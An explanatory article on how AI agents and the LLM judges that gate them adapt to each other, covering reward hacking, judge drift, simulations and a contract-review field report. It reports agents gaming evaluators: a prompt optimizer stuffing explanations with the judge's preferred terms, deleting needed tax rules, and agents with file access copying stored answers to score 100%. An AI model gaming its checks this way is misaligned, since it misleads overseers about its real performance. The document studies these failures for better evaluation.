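# Co-adaptation between AI agents and the automated evaluators that gate them

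## The agent, the gate and the ways each can change

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model (LLM), that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing documents, looking up orders and issuing refunds. Agents produce more work than people have time to read, so the organizations that run them use software to do part of the checking. That software is often a second language model, called an LLM judge.

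*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as a function that takes an item and some context (a rubric, a reference answer, part of an activity log) and returns a verdict, which can be a score, a preference between two candidates or a written critique. Judges became popular because human raters are slow, costly and disagree with each other, while older automatic metrics, which compare an output with a reference text, only suit tasks with a known target. But a basic judge can use only the text it receives. If an agent writes that it has refunded an order, a judge without access to the payment records cannot tell whether it did. Some newer judges can open files, run code or search before giving a verdict. You, Cai and colleagues compared five of these with ordinary reasoning judges on three benchmarks and found no consistent advantage, but the benchmarks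 consist of fixed pairs of answers, so they barely test how well a judge gathers evidence.

LLM judges are rarely the only check on an agent. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, a late-2025 survey of deployed systems, 52% of the 31 respondents to the relevant question used an LLM judge, 74% used human review and 42% used deterministic checks, which are rules applied by ordinary code that a model cannot persuade. Every team that described its judge in the study's interviews also used human review, typically by sending low-confidence cases to experts.

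### What a gate decides

A gate is a point where a verdict has consequences. It can allow or block a single action before the agent takes it, as in coding tools where a model now gives approvals that used to need a person. It can accept or reject a change, such as a new prompt or a new version of the agent. Or it can supply the reward in training, where thousands of verdicts together change the model itself. One judge can do all three, but its errors do more harm in some roles than in others. Wrongly approving a new version is worse than wrongly approving a single action, because the version repeats its mistake with every customer.

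*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) studied the second job at Amazon. Simulated customers talk to each candidate support agent, a judge scores the transcripts, and the agent with the higher score goes live. The researchers compared this gate with a mostly deterministic check of whether the customer's task was complete, using 25 configurations of models from six providers. The two rankings agreed closely across all configurations (a correlation of 0.94), but when two agents' success rates differed by less than 0.1, the gate picked the worse one 31% of the time. The uncertainty on that figure is wide, from about 12% to 50%. Teams deciding whether to ship an update usually face close pairs like these.

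The gate's score is a proxy for true quality, which is how well the agent did the task by the standard the score stands in for. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) defines the proxy gap as g = Ĵ − J, where J and Ĵ are the averages of the true reward R and the proxy reward R̂ over everything the agent produces. If R̂ is always R plus a constant, the judge is too generous but still ranks every output correctly, so the gap does no harm to selection. The judge's errors do harm when they favor some outputs over others and an optimizer is searching for high scores. Reward hacking means raising the proxy score by exploiting those errors instead of doing the task better. The clearest sign is Ĵ rising while J falls, but J can also stay flat.

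In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once somebody optimizes for it.

### How an agent changes

The most familiar way to change an agent is to train its weights, the numerical parameters of its model, though this is not the most common way in deployment. In 14 of the 20 case studies in *Measuring Agents in Production*, teams used off-the-shelf models without further training, partly because a tuned model needs costly retraining whenever the underlying model changes.

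Selection does not change the agent's weights. In best-of-n sampling, the system draws n candidate outputs and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Wahi works through an exact example with five possible outputs. The judge gives its top score to an output that is rare (probability 0.005) and nearly worthless (true reward 0.1). A single draw has an average true reward of 0.31. As n grows, the average true reward of the selected output rises to about 0.68, because the search finds good outputs that the judge also scores highly. It then falls toward 0.1, because with thousands of draws the rare bad output nearly always appears and is selected. The proxy score rises throughout, and all of these changes come from drawing more samples, without any training.

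An agent can change in a third way, through its stored text. Its standing instructions, worked examples and memory shape everything it does later, so one bad line in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of answers. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe a customer-service agent that starts offering refunds nobody asked for after its memory records that refunds earn good feedback. They also wrote 40 test cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and feedback. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed what had scored well before, against the interests of the user or the business. As of late 2025, people did most prompt rewriting themselves, and only 9% of surveyed deployments used automated prompt optimizers. Manual rewriting still counts as adaptation if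 people keep whichever wording passes the gate.

Finally, an agent can retry within a session. A gate that blocks three attempts and passes the fourth has selected for whatever was different about the fourth. The effect ends with the session unless the successful attempt is saved to memory or added to training data.

How badly a given judge gets exploited depends on where its errors lie relative to what the agent can reach, so these routes can't be ranked only by how far each can move an agent from its starting behavior. In a small example from Wahi, a set of policies that barely moves from the baseline, but toward the output that the judge overrates, has a larger worst-case gap (0.40) than a set that moves a long way from the baseline but away from that output (0.33).

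### How an evaluator changes

A judge can change without any decision by the team that relies on it. Many judges run on a vendor's model, and vendors release new versions. *Who Drifted* (2026) rescored the same items with a newer model from the same vendor, and the scores were higher on every rubric, by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Teams also rewrite judges on purpose. Wahi's production study, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), describes two loops. One improves the agent that does the task. In the other, developers run the judge on items that experts have labeled, look at where it disagrees with the experts, edit its prompt and repeat. Wang and colleagues list the usual repairs to evaluators: developers retrain reward models, revise the principles that guide AI judges, swap in stronger judges and add adversarial examples, then optimize the agent against the revised evaluator.

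Regular updates do not guarantee a better judge. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, had judges score a stream of 500 turns from e-commerce conversations, revised the judges' prompts along the way, and abruptly changed the mix of cases after item 214. In one method, a stronger model wrote twelve new scoring rubrics at each update, and the best performer was kept. In one set of streams, this judge's typical error was 58% lower than that of a never-updated judge before the change, but 12% higher just after it. By the end, its error was 25% lower. The updates had apparently fitted the judge to cases that stopped appearing, though the experiment does not prove that this caused the rise in error. The judges also received a human score for every item immediately, which real deployments almost never provide.

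### Four situations

Wahi distinguishes three processes that are easy to confuse. In selection, a fixed procedure picks high-scoring outputs from a fixed generator. In fixed-evaluator adaptation, someone repeatedly revises the agent's weights or prompts against a fixed judge. In co-adaptation, the judge also changes in response to the agent, and the agent then changes in response to the new judge. A simple table can show the combinations of fixed and changing agents and judges.

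| | Judge fixed | Judge moving |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent fixed** | Stable measurement | Judge drift |
| **Agent moving** | Judge staleness or reward hacking | Co-adaptation |

Kleinkop and colleagues use "judge drift" to mean that an unchanged judge loses accuracy because its inputs have changed. In this table, that is staleness, and "drift" means that the judge itself scores the same items differently.

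An imaginary online shop has a support agent. A judge rates each transcript from 1 to 7, and a new version of the agent goes live only if it averages at least 5 on a set of test conversations.

While neither side changes, a 5 in June means what it meant in January. The judge may well be wrong about some things, but it is wrong in the same way each time. (This assumes that customers keep asking for the same things. A product recall could make the judge stale with no change to either model.)

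Now the shop moves its agent to a newer model, which settles complaints with a tool that never appeared in the transcripts used to test the judge. The judge misreads some of these conversations, which is a case of staleness because nobody was trying to raise the score. Suppose instead that the shop's engineers try dozens of prompts and keep the top scorer, which instructs the agent to assure customers that a refund is on its way. The judge cannot see the payment system, so this reward hacking raises the score without increasing the number of refunds.

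If the agent doesn't change but the vendor updates the judge's model, the same transcripts might average 5.3 instead of 5.0. The shop then records an improvement that never happened, and a version that would have failed last month can pass.

Co-adaptation begins when the engineers notice the complaints about missing refunds and add a rubric line requiring the agent to quote a confirmation number. In the next round of prompt search, quoting a number raises the score, whether or not the number is real, so the engineers revise the rubric again. Suppose the average score rises from 5.0 to 5.6 over these months. The agent may have improved, the judge may have become more lenient, or the agent may be exploiting a gap in the new rubric, and the average doesn't show which. Rescoring January's transcripts with June's judge would reveal a general shift in leniency, but not judging errors that only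 June's transcripts trigger. To find those errors, someone has to check the refunds themselves.

### Why agreement with people may not carry over

Teams usually justify a judge by its agreement with human raters on a validation set. In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz explains why that agreement may not last. Dietz distinguishes two uses of LLM judges in search engines and in systems that search before writing an answer. A judge can evaluate finished systems by scoring and ranking them, or it can be a component of one, reordering search results, filtering training data or supplying training labels.

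The argument starts with validation, when researchers check a judge against human ratings on existing systems, few of which contain a judge. Good results encourage developers to build judges into their systems. This often improves the systems by human standards. For example, using an LLM judge to reorder the results of systems entered in TREC, a long-running series of shared evaluations for search, improved several of them according to human assessors. But the systems awaiting evaluation now differ from those used to validate the judge. Their outputs have already passed through something like the evaluator, so a high score partly measures access to the judge's preferences, and inferior systems can win and spread. Dietz compares this to declaring the top 20 results of BM25, a standard ranking formula, to be the relevant documents, which would give BM25 a perfect score whether or not it is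 a good search method.

Dietz therefore wants fresh human judgments on current systems in every evaluation cycle. Dietz argues that panels of automated judges, hidden labels and varied prompts do not solve the problem, because developers can build each of them into a system but cannot embed a human assessor in the same reusable way. Dietz also predicts that automated judges will stop distinguishing good systems from better ones as systems learn to satisfy everything a judge would check. The position paper cites experiments for the separate steps, including the finding that judges become unreliable on systems that contain judges, but it does not measure the whole spiral over time, and the prediction remains untested.

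Agreement with human ratings can also mislead when neither the agent nor the evaluator has changed, because the people may have rated the wrong thing. Bodhwani and colleagues asked three people to rate 150 support conversations, and LLM judges matched their satisfaction ratings well (correlations around 0.83 to 0.85). Yet 57.5% of the conversations that the people found satisfactory had failed the customer's task, almost exactly the failure rate of the whole sample, so the satisfaction ratings did not help identify which conversations had succeeded. A judge told to check whether the agent had resolved the task did much better, with failures making up 20% of the conversations it approved, compared with 40% of the pool it judged. Fresh human ratings therefore help only if raters are asked about the outcome that matters and can see it.

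Almost nobody has followed an agent and its judge together through a long deployment, and companies usually keep such records private. Even in medicine, where one might expect the most caution, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found that most of the evidence on judges is retrospective and relies on archived cases, benchmarks or later comparison with experts. Another review, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), counted a median of three human validators in the 36 studies that involved people. The evidence on co-adaptation therefore comes from partial cases, either simulations where both the agent and the judge change but neither is a real product, or real products where only one of them was observed.

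## An exact simulation of a judge and a policy updated together

The designer of a simulation can define true quality and measure it exactly, which nobody can do for a deployed agent. *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) uses such a simulation to follow a judge and the model it scores through repeated updates to both. Selection alone causes part of what goes wrong in Sarr's loop, and a smaller example can show this first.

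### Selection against a fixed judge

A policy π gives the probability π(y) of a model producing each possible output y. The average true reward is J(π) = Σ π(y)R(y), the average proxy reward is Ĵ(π) = Σ π(y)R̂(y), and the proxy gap is g(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π).

Suppose 1% of a model's outputs exploit the judge. They have a true quality of 0.2, but the judge scores them 0.9. The other 99% have an average quality of 0.7, and the judge scores them all 0.7 because it cannot tell them apart. In best-of-n sampling, an exploit therefore wins whenever the n draws include at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

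| Outputs drawn (n) | Chance that an exploit wins | True quality J | Judge's score Ĵ | Gap g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.695 | 0.702 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.652 | 0.719 | 0.067 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.383 | 0.827 | 0.444 |

Every row uses the same model and judge. A team that checked this judge on 100 random outputs would see no exploits about 37% of the time, and would then probably approve it. Yet the same judge picks a bad output in most searches of 100 candidates. In Wahi's five-output example, true quality rose before it fell because the judge could recognize some good outputs. Here, true quality can only fall because the judge scores all ordinary outputs the same, so searching among them gains nothing.

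One measure of how hard a system is optimizing is how far its policy has moved from its starting point. Researchers usually measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they become more different. For best-of-n, the divergence from the original policy is at most log n − (n−1)/n, a bound that Wahi takes from Beirami and colleagues. The bound is 1.40 for 10 draws, 3.62 for 100 and 5.91 for 1,000, so each tenfold increase in draws raises it by only a little over 2.

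The bound depends only on n, so it is the same for a good judge and a bad one. In the example, the actual divergence at 100 draws is 2.27. If the exploits are replaced with outputs whose true quality is 0.95 and the judge's scores stay the same, the divergence is still 2.27, but this time true quality rises from 0.70 to 0.86.

Distance does limit how much worse the gap can get. Wahi shows that if the judge's errors, R̂ − R, all lie within a range of width M, moving a distance d can change the gap by at most M√(d/2). In the example, M is 0.7 if every ordinary output is worth exactly 0.7. After 10 draws the limit is 0.18, while the gap has actually grown by 0.06. After 100 draws the limit is 0.75, which is no help because the gap could never have grown by more than 0.7. Developers often penalize KL divergence when they train language models. The penalty discourages the policy from moving far,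 but they still have to check whether it is moving toward the judge's errors.

### The simulated loop

In Sarr's simulation, an output is a sequence of four symbols from an alphabet of eight, so there are 8⁴ = 4,096 possible outputs. Each output has a fixed true quality, q\*, which the judge never has access to. The policy and the judge are both gated recurrent units, small neural networks that process a sequence one symbol at a time. Before the loop begins, Sarr trains the judge until its ranking of the outputs partly agrees with q\*.

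One cycle of the baseline loop goes like this:

1. The policy produces outputs according to its current probabilities.
2. The judge scores them.
3. A training step makes high-scoring outputs more probable.
4. The judge trains on data from the updated policy, again without access to q\*.
5. The next cycle starts from the changed policy and the changed judge.

There are only 4,096 possible outputs, so a computer can go through them all and calculate everything without sampling error. Sarr tracks four quantities. The first two are the policy's expected true quality and the average score the judge gives it. The third is the judge's alignment, which is the rank correlation between its scores and q\* (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation). The fourth is the policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability. An entropy near zero means the policy produces the same sequence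 almost every time.

Sarr ran the baseline with five random seeds. True quality jumped in the first iteration and then hardly moved. Most seeds reached about the same level, but one got stuck much lower. By the third iteration the policy was almost deterministic. The judge's alignment fell fastest at the beginning and ended at 0.449. But the judge's average score for the policy's outputs kept rising to the end of the run, so anyone watching only that score would have thought the policy was steadily improving.

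Sarr then changed how the judge learns. The table gives each method's averages at the end of training, using the best setting Sarr found for that method.

| Condition | What happens to the judge | True quality | Judge alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Trains after every policy update | 1.594 | 0.449 |
| Frozen judge | Never changes | 1.610 | 0.718 |
| Slower updates | Trains once per 10 policy updates | 1.912 | 0.674 |
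| Slower updates plus correction | Same, with corrections from true labels on a 5% held-out sample | 1.977 | 0.715 |
| Ensemble | Several judges train, and the policy gets their average score | 1.747 | 0.480 |
| Periodic resets | Returns toward its pretrained state at intervals | 1.770 | 0.718 |
| Oracle anchor | Receives continuous correction toward q\* | 2.214 | 0.993 |

The units of quality are arbitrary, so the oracle run is a useful reference point. It is not a practical method, because the judge has direct access to the answer, but it shows that the policy could find much better outputs with an accurate judge. Slower updates closed about half of the gap between the baseline and the oracle, and adding the correction raised that to 62%. According to Sarr, the correction helped mainly when combined with slower updates. Once the policy has narrowed to a few outputs, a more accurate judge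 changes little.

### Why slowing the judge helped more than freezing it

According to Sarr, the baseline fails because the judge drifts and the policy stops searching. As the policy narrows, the judge trains on fewer distinct outputs, and its scores for all the others can drift.

Freezing the judge tests how much the drift matters, because a frozen judge cannot drift. It kept its original alignment of 0.718, but quality improved by only 0.016, so drift can't be the main reason that quality stalls. A frozen judge keeps its initial errors, and the policy settles on outputs that the judge overrates, much as best-of-n does. Because the scores never change, nothing then moves the policy towards better outputs.

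Sarr attributes the benefit of slower updates to the policy having more time to explore under a judge that has drifted less. That fits the comparison with the baseline, where alignment was far lower and entropy disappeared sooner, but not the comparison with the frozen judge, which had drifted even less and produced worse results. To explain the frozen judge's results, Sarr suggests only that a static judge stops adapting in ways the policy may need.

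At least two explanations are possible. An occasional change in the scores might move the policy away from a poor solution it had settled on. Sarr thinks the periodic resets sometimes did this. Or the judge might have become more accurate about the outputs the policy was producing and less accurate about others, which the alignment figure would not reveal because it covers all 4,096 outputs. The first explanation seems more likely because the slowly updated judge received no true labels that could have made it more accurate, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

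The simulation also doesn't separate the effect of updating the judge slowly from the effect of training it less. Over a run of the same length, a judge that trains once per 10 policy updates gets a tenth as much training as one that trains after every update. A much longer run would show whether the slow schedule prevents the decline or postpones it. The best pace is also unclear. Sarr tried updating the judge every 2, 5 and 10 policy updates, and 10 did best. Never updating it did much worse, so the results must worsen at some slower pace that Sarr did not test.

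### How much a simulation this small can support

The measurements are exact, but the training runs still vary, and with only five of them, the bad baseline seed has a large effect. Sarr found that the ensemble removed this outlier without raising the level that good runs reached, so the ensemble's average, 1.747, is a rough estimate of that level. On that estimate, about half of the gain from slower updates could come from avoiding one bad run in five, and the other half would be a real improvement over a normal baseline run.

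Reporting the best setting for each method also introduces some selection bias. Sarr tried three update schedules for the slower judge, and up to six combinations of schedule and labeled sample size for the version with correction. The best of six noisy results will tend to look better than the best of three, even if the methods are equally good. The 0.065 difference between these two conditions is small enough for this to matter, but both differ from the baseline by much more.

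With periodic resets, the final alignment is 0.718, the same as with the frozen judge. That match would be expected if the last measurement came right after a reset, so it is little evidence of how accurate the judge is between resets.

The simulation's design creates other differences from real systems. It has no prompts, so the ideal policy would produce the single best sequence every time and have an entropy of zero. Low entropy is a problem here only because the policy reaches it too early and on the wrong sequences. A language model has to answer many different requests, and can lose variety on some while still improving on others. The labeled sample is also unrealistically good. Its roughly 205 outputs (5% of 4,096) are chosen evenly from everything the policy could produce, whereas no team can sample evenly from all possible customer-service conversations.

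Sarr presents the simulation as a diagnostic tool, not a model of large systems. It shows that a judge's score can keep rising for the rest of training after real improvement has stopped, and that measurement error can't explain the rise in this setting. The ratio of 10 policy updates to one judge update is specific to these two small networks, and there is no reason to copy it elsewhere. Experiments on language models are needed to find out whether slower judges help in general.

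### Update speed in language models

The language-model version of this loop is self-rewarding training, in which a model writes responses, judges them, and trains on those judgments. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improvement and concluded that collapse is the default outcome of such loops unless developers work to prevent it. A writer and judge that share weights tend to make the same errors. One study in the survey, by Tan and colleagues, found that rewards tied to a model's confidence are especially high for its most confident mistakes.

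The closest parallel to Sarr's comparison of speeds is *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which trained models on math problems without using the correct answers. A "teacher" model produces several solutions to each problem, and the most common final answer becomes the label. The model in training, or "student", earns a reward when it gives that answer.

The researchers compared three teachers. The first was the current student, so the labels changed as fast as the policy. The second was the original model, frozen. The third followed the student slowly. At each step, it kept 99% of its old weights and took 1% from the student, and the share it kept rose to 99.99% by the end of training. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved after training on about 14,000 questions. MATH500 contains competition problems, and GSM8K contains grade-school word problems.

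| Teacher | Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH500 | Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current student | 78.6 | 91.7 | 42.8 | 71.0 |
| Frozen | 78.0 | 88.4 | 45.0 | 76.7 |
| Slowly updated | 80.6 | 94.0 | 49.8 | 78.6 |

The slow teacher did best in every column, as in Sarr's simulation. Zhang and colleagues also checked the labels against the real answers, and the results help explain why. The slow teacher's labels kept getting more accurate, while the frozen teacher's stayed about as accurate as at the start. The accuracy of the current student's labels rose briefly, then collapsed to nearly zero because the student had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. In one example, it worked through a problem correctly and then gave its final answer as 0.

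This mechanism is easier to understand than the one in Sarr's simulation. The teacher and the student are versions of the same model, so the teacher gradually improves at math as the student does. A sudden bad habit in the student takes a long time to reach the teacher. Sarr's judge and policy are separate networks, so skill can't pass between them this way. The same ranking of speeds may therefore have different causes in the two experiments.

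*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) varied update speed more directly. Its system has a policy that answers questions and a generator that writes a scoring rubric for each question. A small, fixed judge applies the rubrics. The policy trains for K steps, then the rubric generator trains for K steps, and so on. The policy's average score on twelve benchmarks was 67.9 at K = 2, 68.5 at K = 10, 68.6 at K = 20, 69.3 at K = 50 and 68.7 at K = 100.

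A middle value of K did best, but only 1.4 points separate the best from the worst, and Li and colleagues describe the results as robust to this choice. K sets the length of both sides' turns, and so how long each side stays fixed while the other learns, whereas Sarr changed how often the judge learns relative to the policy. If rapid switching were a strong cause of instability in this system, K = 2 should have done serious damage, but it didn't.

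### Judges that improve with the policy

Several recent experiments found that updating the evaluator works better than freezing it. When Li and colleagues trained their rubric generator first and then froze it while the policy learned, the policies scored 68.0 and 68.3, against 69.3 when the generator kept updating alongside the policy. *EvoLM* also tested a frozen reward model called Skywork. It was by far the most accurate evaluator on a standard test of reward models, with 86.4% against 46.0% for the rubrics, but it produced the weakest policy, at 59.7. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) found that an evaluator updated on the current policy's responses gave better supervision than its predecessor, with gains on all four writing benchmarks tested.

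*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest successful run. One model, the Challenger, invents tasks that are hard for another, the Solver. A judge scores the Solver's answers, the Solver trains to raise its scores, and then the judge trains too. With a 4-billion-parameter Solver, performance kept improving through ten iterations, while two earlier methods peaked at the second. A version with a frozen judge matched the full system for about three iterations and then leveled off. Its final overall score was 34.5, compared with 37.6 for the full system.

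This looks like the opposite of Sarr's baseline, where an updated judge did no better than a frozen one. The difference is probably due to what the judge learns from. Wang and colleagues warn that an evaluator and a policy can settle on shared shortcuts if they adapt closely to each other without outside evidence. Chu and colleagues try to avoid this by never using the judge's own scores as its training labels. They train it instead on pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how it was made. In some pairs, the Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's because only the Solver has practiced answering. In others, an answer assembled from solved subtasks counts as better than one the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

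These assumptions are not always right. The researchers asked an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, to compare the answers in each pair. It agreed with the Solver-over-Challenger labels 88% of the time at first and about 66% later, as the tasks got harder. It preferred the assembled answers in only 21% of cases in the first iteration, so most of those labels were wrong at that stage. This rose to between 70% and 80% in later iterations. The two types of labels were thus useful at different times, and removing either lowered the final score.

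*J-Zero* also relied on more outside data than its "zero data" label suggests, because its judge started as an off-the-shelf Skywork reward model already trained on a large collection of preferences. Updating the judge instead of freezing it raised scores by 4.4 points on open-ended tasks, which other language models grade, but by only 1.7 points on tasks with checkable answers. The smaller number is the safer estimate of how much the updates improved true quality.

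*EvoLM* makes the riskier assumption, in many of its training pairs, that a recent response from the policy is better than an older one. This is reasonable while the policy is improving. But if the policy began to exploit the judge, the same rule would label the exploits as improvements and train the rubric generator to reward them.

### Collapse without a drifting judge

A loop can also fail for reasons unrelated to the judge's accuracy. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write short programs. The reward came from running each program against tests, so no judge could inflate it. In one condition, they also trained the model to pick the better of two programs and to repair failing ones, using its past attempts as training data.

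With this extra training, the model passed a larger share of tests during training, but its performance on HumanEval, a separate set of 164 programming problems, fell. After five iterations it solved 77.1% of them, compared with 79.6% for a model trained on test results alone. Its KL divergence from the original model was about 34 times the other model's. The difference in HumanEval scores is about four problems in a single training run, and Batjargal and Tomuro do not treat it as significant. They give more weight to the divergence and to the fact that the model's programs got shorter.

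Their explanation is that the two jobs interfere. The same small set of trainable weights has to produce a one-letter answer when picking a program and many lines of code when writing one. Most of the additional training was on repair and very little was on comparison, so the experiment is better evidence about sharing weights between tasks than about judges. It does show that a large divergence and a rising training score can occur together even when the reward is accurate. Chen and colleagues describe a more extreme case from work by Lin, in which models trained on a reliable pass-or-fail reward for code first improved and then collapsed, sometimes to near zero.

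*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) also gives theoretical support for self-rewarding, with guarantees for repeated training in which a response's reward is its log-probability under the current model. Each round makes likely responses more likely. This helps when the model's most likely responses are also its best, and in that case the loss of entropy that Sarr treats as a warning sign is part of the method. When the most likely response is wrong, the training reinforces the error.

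### How much outside evidence prevents collapse

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested language-model versions of several of Sarr's conditions. Their model solves GSM8K problems, and a judge reads each solution and answers "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the log-probability the judge assigns to "Yes". When the model acted as its own judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a model trained with the real answers.

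Using the current model as the judge made little difference compared with using a frozen copy of the original, which agrees with Sarr's comparison of the baseline and the frozen judge. With much longer training, accuracy in the self-judging run fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", which made the judge more likely to approve them. Two frozen judges from other model families had already begun to mislead the policy in the shorter runs, so this can happen even when the judge doesn't change.

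Rentschler and Roberts then used the average verdict of four judges, three of them frozen models from different families. Training became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the policy found wrong solutions that most of the judges approved. Sarr's ensemble also made results more consistent without improving on what good runs already reached.

When Rentschler and Roberts put the correct answer into 10% of the judge's prompts, accuracy stayed stable through the extended training. With 1%, it slipped only slightly. Sarr's results point the same way, since the oracle anchor did best by a wide margin. But Rentschler and Roberts needed far less outside evidence and did not have to slow the judge down.

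Nobody knows how far this result extends. Chen and colleagues describe the amount of outside evidence that a loop needs to stay stable as an open question. The answer to a GSM8K problem is a single number that the judge can compare directly with the solution. For a support conversation or a legal document, a person with the right knowledge would have to write the equivalent of that answer, which might take several pages.

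## Contract-review agents optimized against an LLM judge

Contract review is one of the fields where an expert has to write the reference answers that a judge uses. Over several months in 2026, the engineer Vansh Wahi ran loops in production that automatically rewrote prompts to raise a score, mostly for agents that review contracts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi's account of how the scores went wrong, covers ten suites (fixed sets of test cases), nine from legal and commercial review and one on code quality.

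In seven of the suites, each case is a contract clause that human reviewers had already assessed as part of their work. The agent must decide whether the clause breaks a policy, quote the offending words and explain the problem. Ordinary code compares the decision and quotation with the reviewer's, and an LLM judge decides whether the two explanations mean the same thing. Two other suites require free-form edits or findings, which a judge compares with written statements of what a good answer contains. In the code suite, the model under test is itself a judge that rates software directories from 1 to 5, and the loop is meant to bring its ratings closer to reference scores.

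This is a field report by one author about internal systems that nobody else can inspect. All the models came from one vendor's family. Most suites have fewer than 20 cases, and each pass rate comes from a single run, although rerunning an unchanged suite usually changed the result by at most one case. Wahi recorded failures as they came up during other work, so the list can't show how common each one is.

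### Who proposes, grades and applies a change

Wahi's system, PROCTOR, divides the work of improving a prompt among four language-model roles. Only one of them, the Orchestrator, can open files, run tests or change the prompt. One iteration goes like this:

1. The Orchestrator runs the agent on the test cases and collects the failures.
2. The Critic reads the failures and diagnoses their cause, without suggesting any wording.
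3. The Optimizer drafts a small edit to the agent's prompt.
4. The Orchestrator runs mechanical checks on the edit.
5. The Teacher, which is an LLM judge, reads the edit and decides whether it is general, concise and workable.
6. The Orchestrator applies the edit, runs the agent again and keeps the edit only if the pass rate has not fallen.

If the checks or the Teacher reject an edit, the Optimizer gets up to three attempts to revise it before the Orchestrator restores the last good prompt. The loop stops after three iterations without improvement. The Critic, Optimizer and Teacher start each iteration with no memory of earlier ones, so anything carried over is in the prompt and a scorecard, which people can read.

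A simpler loop tunes the code-quality judge. That judge never scores the contract agents, so the study does not show an agent and its judge automatically adapting to each other. The agents adapted to fixed judges, and people changed the evaluation around them when they repaired it after an incident. PROCTOR grew out of those repairs, and at least two of the failures below happened in earlier versions with fewer restrictions.

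### Higher scores without better work

The judge that compared explanations gave too much weight to wording. In one case, the agent and the human reviewer both objected to a revenue target in a services agreement. The agent's reason was that a contractor can't control revenue, while the reviewer's was that the target belonged in a different type of contract. The judge failed the agent because its explanation lacked a particular phrase.

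The Optimizer exploited this weakness by editing the prompt so that every explanation began with a standard preamble full of the judge's preferred terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in identifying defects stayed the same.

The percentages come from very few cases. No suite that uses this judge has more than 19, so 23.1% must be 3 out of 13, and 80.0% must be 4 out of 5, 8 out of 10 or 12 out of 15. Unless Wahi pooled several suites, the two figures come from different sets of explanations. The judge had also been failing some correct explanations, so 23.1% was probably too low. The unchanged precision is the stronger evidence that the agent got no better at the job.

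Even in law, a prompt can earn a higher score from an LLM judge without gaming it. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a judge's written criticism over six rounds to tune prompts for four models that answer Swiss law exam questions. On 2,541 questions not used in tuning, scores from the same judge rose by 2.8 to 6.7 points out of 100. When a second judge graded answers written with the same prompts, those tuned on a lenient judge gained 3.5 to 12.1 points with a strict one, while those tuned on the strict judge gained only 1.0 to 5.8 points with the lenient one. The latter gained less because the strict judge's criticism had filled them with instructions fitted to single cases, such as which articles of the criminal code to avoid in a defamation question.

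If a gain persists under a different judge, it can't come entirely from one judge's preferred vocabulary. But two judges can share a preference, such as for longer answers. Elganayni and colleagues read ten answers with the largest gains and found fuller, more methodical legal analysis. All ten were also longer than before, and nobody scored the answers by hand.

In another of Wahi's incidents, the error came from the labels, not the judge. A data pipeline turned reviewers' feedback into labels by searching each record for a certain string. When the string was missing, the pipeline labeled the clause acceptable, even if the reviewer's comment said the opposite. One mislabeled agreement lacked tax clauses that its jurisdiction requires. The agent correctly flagged the omission, but the judge relied on the label and counted the flag as a false alarm. The Optimizer then deleted the tax rules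 from the prompt, which brought the agent closer to the label but removed the rules it needed to catch the same omission in other agreements.

A few wrong labels do limited harm when a team only averages scores, but they do more in a loop like this one, which writes a rule to remove each individual failure. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiments, a small share of correct answers kept training stable. Outside evidence can have that effect only if it is correct, and the loop here followed a wrong label as readily as a correct one.

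The judge-tuning loop failed in a different way. In an early version, the model that rewrote the judge's prompt replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge returned prose instead of ratings, and the program that read its output silently recorded a 3 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, so the loop promoted the broken prompt as its best candidate, and the mistake went unnoticed until a human audit.

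Scoring everything 3 can beat a real judge because the loop used mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's scores and the reference scores. If experts score five directories 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, a judge that ranks them perfectly but always scores one point too high has an error of 1.0. Giving every directory a 3 produces an error of 0.4, even though it doesn't distinguish better code from worse. Checking whether the scores varied, or whether they put the directories in roughly the right order, would have exposed the empty prompt.

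The largest distortions came from agents with file access, which found stored answers from earlier evaluations and copied them. These agents scored 100% on all six affected suites. The table shows how many cases the agents passed after Wahi removed the stored answers and the agents' file tools.

| Suite | Cases | Reported passes | Passes when clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial contract analysis | 47 | 47 | 32 (68.1%) |
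| Co-employment risk | 19 | 19 | 15 (78.9%) |
| Template completeness | 18 | 18 | 15 (83.3%) |
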